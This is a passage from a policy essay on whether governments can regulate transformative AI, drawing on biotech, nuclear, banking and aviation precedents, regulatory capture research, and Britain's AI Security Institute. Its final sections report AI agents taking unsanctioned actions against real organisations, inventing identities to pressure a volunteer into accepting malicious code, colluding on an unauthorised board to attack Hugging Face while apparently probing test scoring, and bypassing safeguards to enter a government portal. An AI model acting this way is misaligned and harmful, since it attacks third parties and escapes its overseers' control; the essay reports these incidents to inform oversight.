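In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some feared they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. They had no accidents to learn from and no reliable estimate of the risk. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

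They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Work that looked harmless could be done on an ordinary laboratory bench. Riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and researchers were to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grants. Companies, which did not depend on those grants, complied voluntarily.

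Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research. As the research continued without accidents, the NIH relaxed its guidelines, starting with a major revision at the end of 1978, and exempted most experiments within a few years. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. The precautions delayed some research and cost money, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 call for a pause, came to see the whole effort as an overreaction. If he was right, the rules were mildly excessive, and officials corrected them quickly because they had written guidelines instead of a statute.

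The episode shows that scientists and officials could agree on strict rules under great uncertainty and then loosen them as evidence came in. The good outcome doesn't prove that the precautions worked, because the experiments may never have been dangerous. Conditions were also unusually favourable. The main researchers knew each other, most depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. The organisers also chose an agenda without biological weapons, the subject on which governments would have found it hardest to cooperate.

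The NIH's oversight of genetic research still had a gap, because the agency could punish only researchers who wanted its funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with genetically modified cells before his university's review board had given its approval. The NIH responded by withdrawing some of his grants.

### Nuclear power

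Nuclear regulators had to estimate the chance of accidents that had hardly ever happened. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975. Four years later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening.

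A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had made a similar mistake but recovered in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send new instructions to its customers, but it had not done so by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island. That accident nevertheless released little radiation. The two million people living nearby received a smaller dose, on average, than they would from a chest X-ray, and radiation from an accident at an American commercial reactor has never killed anyone.

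American nuclear regulators did well at preventing accidents, but critics think they regulated far too heavily. Winter and Bullock claim that overregulation caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, and a rough calculation suggests that a number of that size is plausible. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power killed fewer than 0.1. American reactors now produce nearly 800 terawatt-hours a year. If the country had built twice as many reactors and used the extra electricity to replace coal, the European figures would imply about 20,000 fewer deaths a year, or 200,000 in a decade.

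The weaker part of the claim is that regulation was to blame. Rules multiplied in the 1970s, and owners had to rebuild parts of half-finished plants to meet them. But utilities eventually cancelled every American reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978, the five years before the Three Mile Island accident, as demand for electricity fell short of forecasts and borrowing became more expensive. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labour. Safety rules caused some of those expenses, so the effect of regulation is hard to separate from that of other causes.

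The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mandate made overregulation more likely. Its job was to prevent harm from radiation, and nuclear accident reports did not count people who died from coal smoke because a reactor was delayed. Congress told the commission only in 2024 to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

Japan made the opposite mistake and regulated nuclear power too loosely. Its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted the industry. In 2008 the operator of the Fukushima plant calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, far above the height the plant was built to withstand. It did not strengthen the defences, and it gave the regulator this figure only days before the disaster of March 2011. About 2,300 people in the prefecture later died from the hardships of evacuation and displacement, while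 the government has attributed one death to radiation. The evacuation's toll suggests that lax regulation can lead directly to an excessive response.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators have to judge how much capital a bank needs. An international agreement reached in Basel in 1988 required banks to hold capital worth 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted by its supposed risk.

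These weights let banks hold less capital against similar risks. Ordinary home loans counted at half their value, so a bank with $100 of them needed $4 of capital. From 2002, American rules counted securities with the highest credit ratings at 20% of their value. A bank could sell its loans, buy highly rated securities made from similar loans, and need $1.60. It still depended on homeowners to repay their loans, but it needed less than half as much capital to absorb losses. The companies that issued the securities paid the agencies that rated them.

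A second Basel agreement, in 2004, let large banks estimate some risks with their own models. In June 2007 Britain's Financial Services Authority allowed Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, to do this. Its capital requirement fell, and in July the bank announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In September its customers queued in the streets to withdraw their savings. Most American commercial banks had not yet adopted the agreement when the financial crisis began, so it can't have been the main cause in the United States.

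Between 2008 and 2012, 465 American banks failed, and US unemployment rose from 5% to 10% within two years. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, concluded in 2011 that it had been avoidable. The commission faulted the Federal Reserve in particular for not using its power to set prudent standards for mortgage lending.

Central banks employed hundreds of economists, who could understand the models as well as the bankers did, so the problem was not a lack of qualified staff. Many of these economists shared the bankers' belief that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. Regulators later added a rule that limits a bank's total borrowing without weighting assets by risk. This rule is cruder than the ones it supplements but harder for banks to game.

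### Which victims people see

Regulators tend to err in the direction that draws the least criticism. The parents of a child harmed by an approved drug know whom to blame, while a patient who dies because a drug came late usually never learns that it existed. This pushes drug and nuclear regulators towards caution. Bank regulators faced the opposite pressure before 2008, because risky lending pleased borrowers, bankers and politicians for years before anybody lost money.

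AI regulators could face pressure both to allow too much and to block too much. While AI products are popular and nothing terrible has happened, stopping one would look like needless obstruction. After a visible disaster, the same officials might block almost everything, including systems that would speed up medical research.

Too much regulation is usually easier to correct than too little. If a safe AI system arrives five years late, people still get most of its benefits, although some will have died in the meantime. A catastrophe that permanently removed human control could not be corrected. Winter and Bullock reply that AI's benefits might be as large as its risks, because a powerful system could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. That is a good reason to consider the harm from delay, but it justifies haste only if the system is more likely to prevent such a disaster than to cause one,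 which is what a regulator would be trying to find out. The history of nuclear power supports a different worry, that a supposedly temporary regulatory burden can last for decades.

### Would an AI regulator have the same advantages?

Kelsey's greatest advantage was that she could withhold approval without proving that thalidomide was dangerous. A bank supervisor who wanted to stop a profitable practice had to make the case against it. American frontier developers do not generally need permission to release a model, so a US AI regulator would currently be closer to the bank supervisor's position. Legislators could require such permission without any scientific breakthrough.

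In-house experts matter, but less than the argument about salaries suggests. The FDA stopped thalidomide with only a dozen doctors, while financial regulators with hundreds of economists did not prevent the financial crisis. Experts also need managers who listen to them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had overruled their specialists on the lightning protection of another Boeing aircraft, the 787. An AI agency could probably recruit a few dozen very good people despite the difference in pay. They probably could not judge frontier models as well as Kelsey judged drug trials, because medicine already had accepted standards of evidence.

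In the two clearest cases of lax regulation, the party that would profit from a low estimate of risk supplied the estimate. The FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS, and bank regulators relied on the banks' models and on ratings that the issuers had paid for. A safety case written by an AI system's developer would have the same weakness unless somebody else could repeat the tests. The scientists at Asilomar also assessed the risks of their own work, and if anything erred towards caution, but few of them stood to make money from a lenient rule.

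Independent investigators are useful because they can blame the regulator as well as the company. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB named the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach as part of the probable cause. But the NTSB can only make recommendations. Some were still open eighteen months after the collision, when *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) said that all 50 had to be carried out to prevent another such accident. A government could set up a similar body for AI even if nobody yet knew how to make AI safe. The auditors Illinois will require are a weaker substitute because the developers will hire them.

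People would find it harder to agree on what counts as harm from transformative AI. Everyone recognises the harm in a plane crash, and would recognise it in a system that killed millions of people. But catastrophe could also come through a slow handover of decisions to machines, which could look like ordinary progress at every step. Before 2008, many politicians similarly saw the growth of risky mortgages as a welcome rise in home ownership.

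The largest difference between aviation and AI is in how useful past failures are for preventing later ones. Aviation became safer over half a century in which investigators could study thousands of accidents, and many of the aircraft they studied stayed in service long enough for the lessons to be applied to them. AI also produces frequent small failures, such as the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. But developers replace their models within months, and a lesson about one model may not apply to the next.

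Near misses could supply some of the missing experience if small failures have the same causes as large ones. A system that tried clumsily to gain resources or avoid being switched off would warn developers and officials, but one that behaved well whenever it recognised a test might give no warning. In the abrupt route to catastrophe, the first serious failure could be the catastrophe itself.

People also have to act on a warning. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the system pushing the nose down, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not know about it. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airliners at Washington, and recommendations from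 its own local controllers, but did not act in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

Aviation could recover even from these failures. After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and Congress changed the law on certification. A regulator that learns only from disasters can still reduce the number of later plane crashes, but it could not protect people from a catastrophe they could not recover from. An AI regulator would therefore have to stop a system because of its estimated risk, which the FAA failed to do with the 737 MAX in December 2018.

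## Whose interests would an AI regulator serve?

The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying in December 2018 after its own analysts had estimated how many people might die. Better analysis might not have changed that decision. An AI regulator could likewise understand a danger and still put somebody else's interests before the public's. The companies it oversees might sway it, and so might politicians who want to use AI for their own ends.

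### How an industry captures its regulator

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can force people to pay for something or to stop doing something, which no company can do alone. Stigler listed four favours an industry may want: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. He expected every industry with enough political influence to try to keep out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the main American air routes, had not admitted a new major airline since 1938.

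Stigler estimated that limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Refiners preferred the limits because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery.

The $5 billion came to roughly $25 for each of about 200 million Americans. Hardly anyone would study oil policy, let alone campaign against it, to save $25 a year, while a refiner could gain millions. The refiners were also few enough to organise. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who thought compact groups could act together more easily than large, scattered ones. Stigler added that voters cannot decide such questions one at a time and instead elect representatives with wide discretion. He believed a direct, informed vote would have rejected the import limits.

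Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the railways specialised in long hauls and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were good. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. This supports a weaker claim than Stigler's famous one, because private interests clearly mattered, but so did the state of the roads, which a public-spirited official would also have considered. *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a 2022 ProMarket collection, accepts that political distortions are widespread but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

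Stigler said little about what happens inside an agency. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed later models of politicians, a regulator and a company. The politicians cannot observe the company, so they depend on the regulator to report what it finds. If reporting a finding would cost the company money, the company gains from the regulator's silence and can share that gain with the official responsible.

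Suppose that hiding a bad safety test is worth $100 million to an AI developer. Because bribery is illegal, the developer has to reward an official indirectly, such as with a future job, and suppose this costs it $5 for every dollar of benefit the official receives. It could still offer the official $20 million in benefits. Honesty and the fear of prison keep most officials from accepting, but no agency could match such an offer with a bonus. It is cheaper to have several people see each test result, so that the company would have to win over all of them.

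The "revolving door", through which officials leave to work for companies they used to regulate, makes such rewards more credible. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021) show in a formal model that a company signals that it rewards leniency when it hires former officials. But they find that banning all such jobs is usually worse than a rule that depends on what the official reported while in office. A total ban would be especially awkward for AI, because an agency that already struggles to recruit experts would have to tell them they could never go back to the companies it regulates.

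Companies can also influence a regulator without rewarding anyone. Officials who get most of their information from an industry may come to see its problems the way the industry does. Yet shutting companies out has drawbacks. In Tai's model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, some lobbying produces information that improves policy, so complete immunity from influence is not always best. An AI agency would need to get information from developers without having to rely on their interpretation of it.

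### The evidence on AI companies

The most detailed evidence about how AI companies exert influence comes from interviews. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, neither a foolish rule that companies had nothing to do with nor a good rule that they helped to write is capture.

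In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, mainly in the United States. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. In 15 of the interviews, experts described companies setting the agenda, for instance by telling officials that regulation would make the US lose a race with China, or by publishing voluntary safety policies that became the starting point for law. In ten, they described influence through universities, whose researchers often need the industry's money and computers. The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies had no chance to dispute these accounts.

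In lobbying records, companies outnumber everyone else. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. That same year, AI companies and their allies accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI.

Campaign money has since grown much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. AI companies therefore do not share a single interest that a regulator could serve, although opponents of strict rules have raised far more money.

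It is less clear what the money buys. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the November midterm elections. Stigler's theory depends on voters not paying attention, but these voters were paying attention. Few of them will follow the drafting of an audit requirement next year, though, while the companies' lawyers certainly will. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, started looking for Democratic lobbyists soon after the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

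In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies influence officials by sending them more technical material than anyone can check. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI dockets, such as proposed rules and requests for information. In comments of equal length, businesses offered less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do not appear to be a means of capture. That is mildly reassuring, but comments are the most visible form of influence, and the experts in the 2024 interviews were more concerned about private meetings and dinners.

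In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and attempts to get around existing law. But these are tactics, which may fail, and an executive who says a rule would stifle innovation may be right. Under the interview study's definition, neither case is capture unless it results in worse policy.

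### Rules that favour the largest companies

Companies can also profit from strict rules if their rivals find it harder to comply. Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), warns that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. The R Street Institute applies to AI an older theory about "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from them. Here, safety advocates are the Baptists and established companies are the bootleggers. The two groups can support the same rules without conspiring.

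Good rules can also have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval, which may protect patients but costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. The banking reforms that Congress passed in 2010 similarly drove many small banks out of business. A more concentrated market is a drawback of regulation, but it doesn't prove that the large companies designed the rules or that the public lost overall.

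There is only limited evidence that AI companies want such barriers. The effect of AI policy on competition came up in only three of the 17 expert interviews in 2024, and one of those experts thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. The much lower cost of DeepSeek V3's final training run has since weakened this argument, so established companies may have more to gain from barriers than they seemed to in early 2024. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep rivals out. It adds that other groups might sway a regulator, since AI could threaten many people's work and status. If a professional association persuaded officials to ban a safe AI system from its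 members' field, it would be doing what Stigler described, and the AI companies would lose out.

Accusations of capture can be self-serving too. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes companies that complain of capture to defeat regulation they dislike. People who distrust big companies are the most likely to believe the complaint, so it can turn the industry's natural critics against a law.

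A company can also accept regulation while moving the burden onto somebody else. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies might try to exempt the developers of general-purpose models from requirements and impose them on the businesses that use those models. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows mathematically how this might make AI products less safe. In its model, one company builds a base model, another adapts it for a particular use, and both decide how much to spend on safety. If a badly designed law makes the second company spend a minimum amount, the first can cut its own spending and rely on the second, and the product can end up less safe than it would have been without the law. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the effect in the AI industry. The paper also finds that better-designed rules can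 improve safety and leave both companies better off, so companies' support for a rule isn't enough reason to distrust it.

### Tabarrok's objection and the replies

Some critics think regulation could make a catastrophe more likely. Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that politicians have little reason to care about harm that falls after their term or outside their borders. Governments also compete with each other and want AI for their armed forces. A government that controlled AI would therefore tend to push it forward for its own purposes, and would neglect the global, long-term risks that safety advocates want it to reduce.

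The post drew a long discussion on LessWrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that advocates of regulation know it often misfires or ends in capture, but argue that "we have to try" because a world without AGI regulation is in even more danger. He compared regulating AGI to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that advocates had thought much about capture, and said he had hardly seen them write about it. He also rejected the reasoning behind "we have to try". He thought the strictest proposals had a significant chance of causing catastrophe themselves, either through totalitarianism or because governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe.

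Another commenter asked why anyone who distrusts politicians for thinking only until the next election would trust companies that think only until the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that companies are better at weighing future costs. A farmer about to retire, for example, will not exhaust his soil, because he would get less for the farm. That holds for damage to his own land, but he could drain the groundwater under his neighbours' farms without lowering the price of his own, and an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company that caused it. Tabarrok agreed that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways and said the question was whether governments could improve them.

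Matthew Barnett, another participant, proposed a way to weigh the deaths caused by delay against the risk of extinction. About 0.7% of people die in a normal year. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of 0.7% of the people now alive. Someone who cared only about people now alive should accept the delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo expected a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI to improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett, who put the total risk at not much more than 10%, found that hard to believe.

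Neither figure includes the chance of capture. Suppose a law that delays AI by a year would reduce the risk by five points if it worked and increase it by two if it were captured. By Barnett's standard, the law would be worth passing if it had at least a 39% chance of working. If capture would instead add five points, the law would need a 57% chance. Kokotajlo's surgery can therefore be worthwhile even if it usually fails, but only if the harm from failure is much smaller than the benefit from success.

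To defend his conclusion, Tabarrok would have to show that regulation makes governments more dangerous than they would otherwise be. His points about national rivalry and military use don't show this, because a government can build military AI without regulating companies. Supporters of regulation have to name a rule that would reduce the risk even after lobbyists and politicians had altered it, because showing that the alternative is bad isn't enough.

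Kokotajlo opposed increasing AI regulation in general. His minimum proposal was to make companies tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. He also saw an advantage in a complete pause, because a simple rule is harder to capture than a complicated one. He feared that a selective pause would spare the large companies that most needed to stop.

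### When politicians use the power for themselves

A government with power over AI developers can misuse that power even if no company has captured the regulator. Dickinson warns that technology-specific laws invite selective enforcement.

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. The department said that it did not intend to use Claude for either banned purpose, and that a contractor should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction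 against the measures.

The government reasonably argued that an army can't easily depend on a supplier that may refuse an order, and it could have bought from another company. Declaring Anthropic a security risk went further, because it threatened the company's business with other military contractors. The dispute also makes later decisions harder to judge. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June on national security grounds, outsiders could not easily tell whether officials were responding to a danger or acting against an opponent.

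Political pressure can also help a company's managers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 during a scandal about his private life that also raised security concerns. Five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him, and by 23 November they had done so. Nvidia needs export licences from the same administration to sell its advanced chips in China, so its directors had a reason to listen even if nobody mentioned licences. Five Democratic senators said that Americans deserved to know why the president had intervened.

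None of these episodes required an AI safety law. Officials used military procurement, export controls and personal pressure, all of which a government has whether or not it regulates AI. Relying on older, general laws, as Dickinson prefers, would therefore not have prevented them. A statute that set out when officials may restrict a model, and let a court review their reasons, might have protected the companies better. But a power to license every frontier model would give a vindictive administration a much stronger way to punish companies than it has now. The danger depends mostly on how much discretion the law leaves to officials, and on whether anyone independent can overrule them.

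### Telling a captured rule from a sound one

Companies that ask for rules often have selfish reasons. One expert in the 2024 interviews said that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that only their competitors would have to pay for changes. But a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would ask for rules too. It might be willing to spend more time on safety if its rivals had to do the same, and a binding rule is the most reliable way to make them. A company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule is good. Its opposition is weak evidence too, because companies sometimes oppose bad rules for good reasons.

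Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a book on regulatory capture, complain that most people who allege it make no serious attempt to show cause and effect, according to a review by Philip Wallach. They reserve the term for regulation that an industry has deliberately and repeatedly turned away from the public interest. In their conclusion, they write that capture varies in degree and that governments can prevent it.

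These definitions suggest a test with three questions:

1. Does the rule protect the public noticeably less well than a practicable alternative would?
2. Did the industry's influence cause the difference?
3. Could the officials check what the industry told them?

A rule is captured if the answer to the first two questions is yes. The third is useful because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts in the 2024 interviews named 14 goals for AI regulation. If officials changed a rule because of evidence that outsiders could also examine, the companies probably persuaded them honestly. A change deserves suspicion, even when its effect is uncertain, if officials had only the companies' word to go on.

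The FAA's decision to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual fails on all three counts. Keeping it in would have had almost no downside for the public, Boeing asked to leave it out, and the officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had redesigned the system.

The EU's AI Act is a more favourable example. Cédric O, a former French minister who had helped found the AI company Mistral, lobbied for an exemption that would have benefited it. The final law does exempt open-source models from some duties, which helped Mistral, but models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk get no such exemption and face the strictest duties. An exemption based on who made a model would have been much harder to defend.

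Sometimes the evidence is too thin to tell whether a company influenced its regulator. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling chips to China. According to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise, Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 2026. A faster response was probably possible. But a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and referring a suspected crime to prosecutors can mean taking it more seriously. The sequence of events alone can't show whether Nvidia caused the delay, though records of what its lawyers said to the agents and who decided to transfer the case could.

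## What has government oversight of AI achieved so far?

Public bodies have been testing advanced AI models and writing rules for their developers for about three years. Their record is too short to show whether governments can handle transformative AI, but it does show whether each body saw a danger before the developer did, how fast it acted, and whether it could compel anyone to do anything. The answers differ too much between London, Washington, Brussels and the US states for a single verdict on "government" to be very informative.

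### Britain's testers

The UK government set up the body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to find out what the most advanced models can do. AISI tests models for developers who agree to cooperate but does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

AISI is well funded for a body of this kind. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. AISI's technical team grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its *Blog*, to more than 100 people by 2025, some of whom had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. AISI can't match the companies' pay, but it has hired people who could work for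 them, so at least one public agency of this size can recruit experts.

Much of AISI's best-known work in 2026 concerned hacking. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker can take over in 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April, completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A later version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and completed a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to complete.

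These networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected company.

AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* recounts that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

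The exact figures are uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the test can barely measure those models. The pattern still matters for the argument about competence, because AISI underestimated exponential growth, as the International Energy Agency did with solar power, but revised its estimate within three months.

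AISI apparently did not see the danger of Mythos Preview before Anthropic, which had itself argued when it introduced the model that it was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). AISI contributed a check by an organisation with no product to sell. This has some value because, as Pinsent Masons reports, some commentators suspect that developers publicise alarming incidents to show off how powerful their products are.

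### When the testers lost control of a test

In late July AISI had an accident of its own while running a hacking challenge with seven models. All seven worked as agents, taking many steps without a person directing each one. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters because it wanted to measure the most they could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

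That is nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates are weak evidence of how these models behave elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring detected strange traffic only on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of that alert. The episode was a failure of technical judgement by people who are very good at it. Nobody had been watching the agents live. AISI also admits that it had described some tasks wrongly, so that they seemed impossible to solve by the intended route, and that it had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved.

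But AISI then publicly disclosed its mistakes within weeks, tightened its controls and arranged for METR, an independent research group, to review what had happened. The FAA took much longer to be as candid about the 737 MAX. AISI had less to lose, though, because nobody had died and no large industry depended on its approval.

The behaviour began before AISI discovered it. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

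After the accident, AISI tested in full simulation whether other models would do something similar. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had again let AISI switch off its filters. AISI published the results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began to release Astra. OpenAI may have heard them earlier, but no British law would have required it to delay the release.

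### What AISI cannot demand

AISI depends on voluntary agreements for access to models, and these can fail when it most needs them. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a June debate in which a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. By September, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to an AISI letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Politico had reported that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had examined them.

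On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as a resumption of testing after the Trump administration blocked foreign testers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

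The government could ask Parliament to give AISI legal powers. Asked about this in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and she did not promise AISI any powers (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government's update on AI of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI, although Narayan said in October that he would amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has asked the government whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient.

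Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, made the same complaint more concretely in a May debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. She said AISI's analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. AISI concentrates on catastrophic risks, so this is a slightly unfair test. But even if it had predicted the images exactly, it could only have asked xAI to act.

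### Two intrusions that no regulator found

Both of the following incidents happened inside OpenAI, where an outside tester would have had little chance of seeing them.

In July OpenAI ran a hacking test with about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) then reconstructed much of what had happened. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they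 were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

The victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was the source. METR, a private research group, produced the independent account, which it could do because OpenAI cooperated.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times reports that the model was still in training and had bypassed its safeguards. The Australian government received a report of the intrusion on 10 September, 84 days later.

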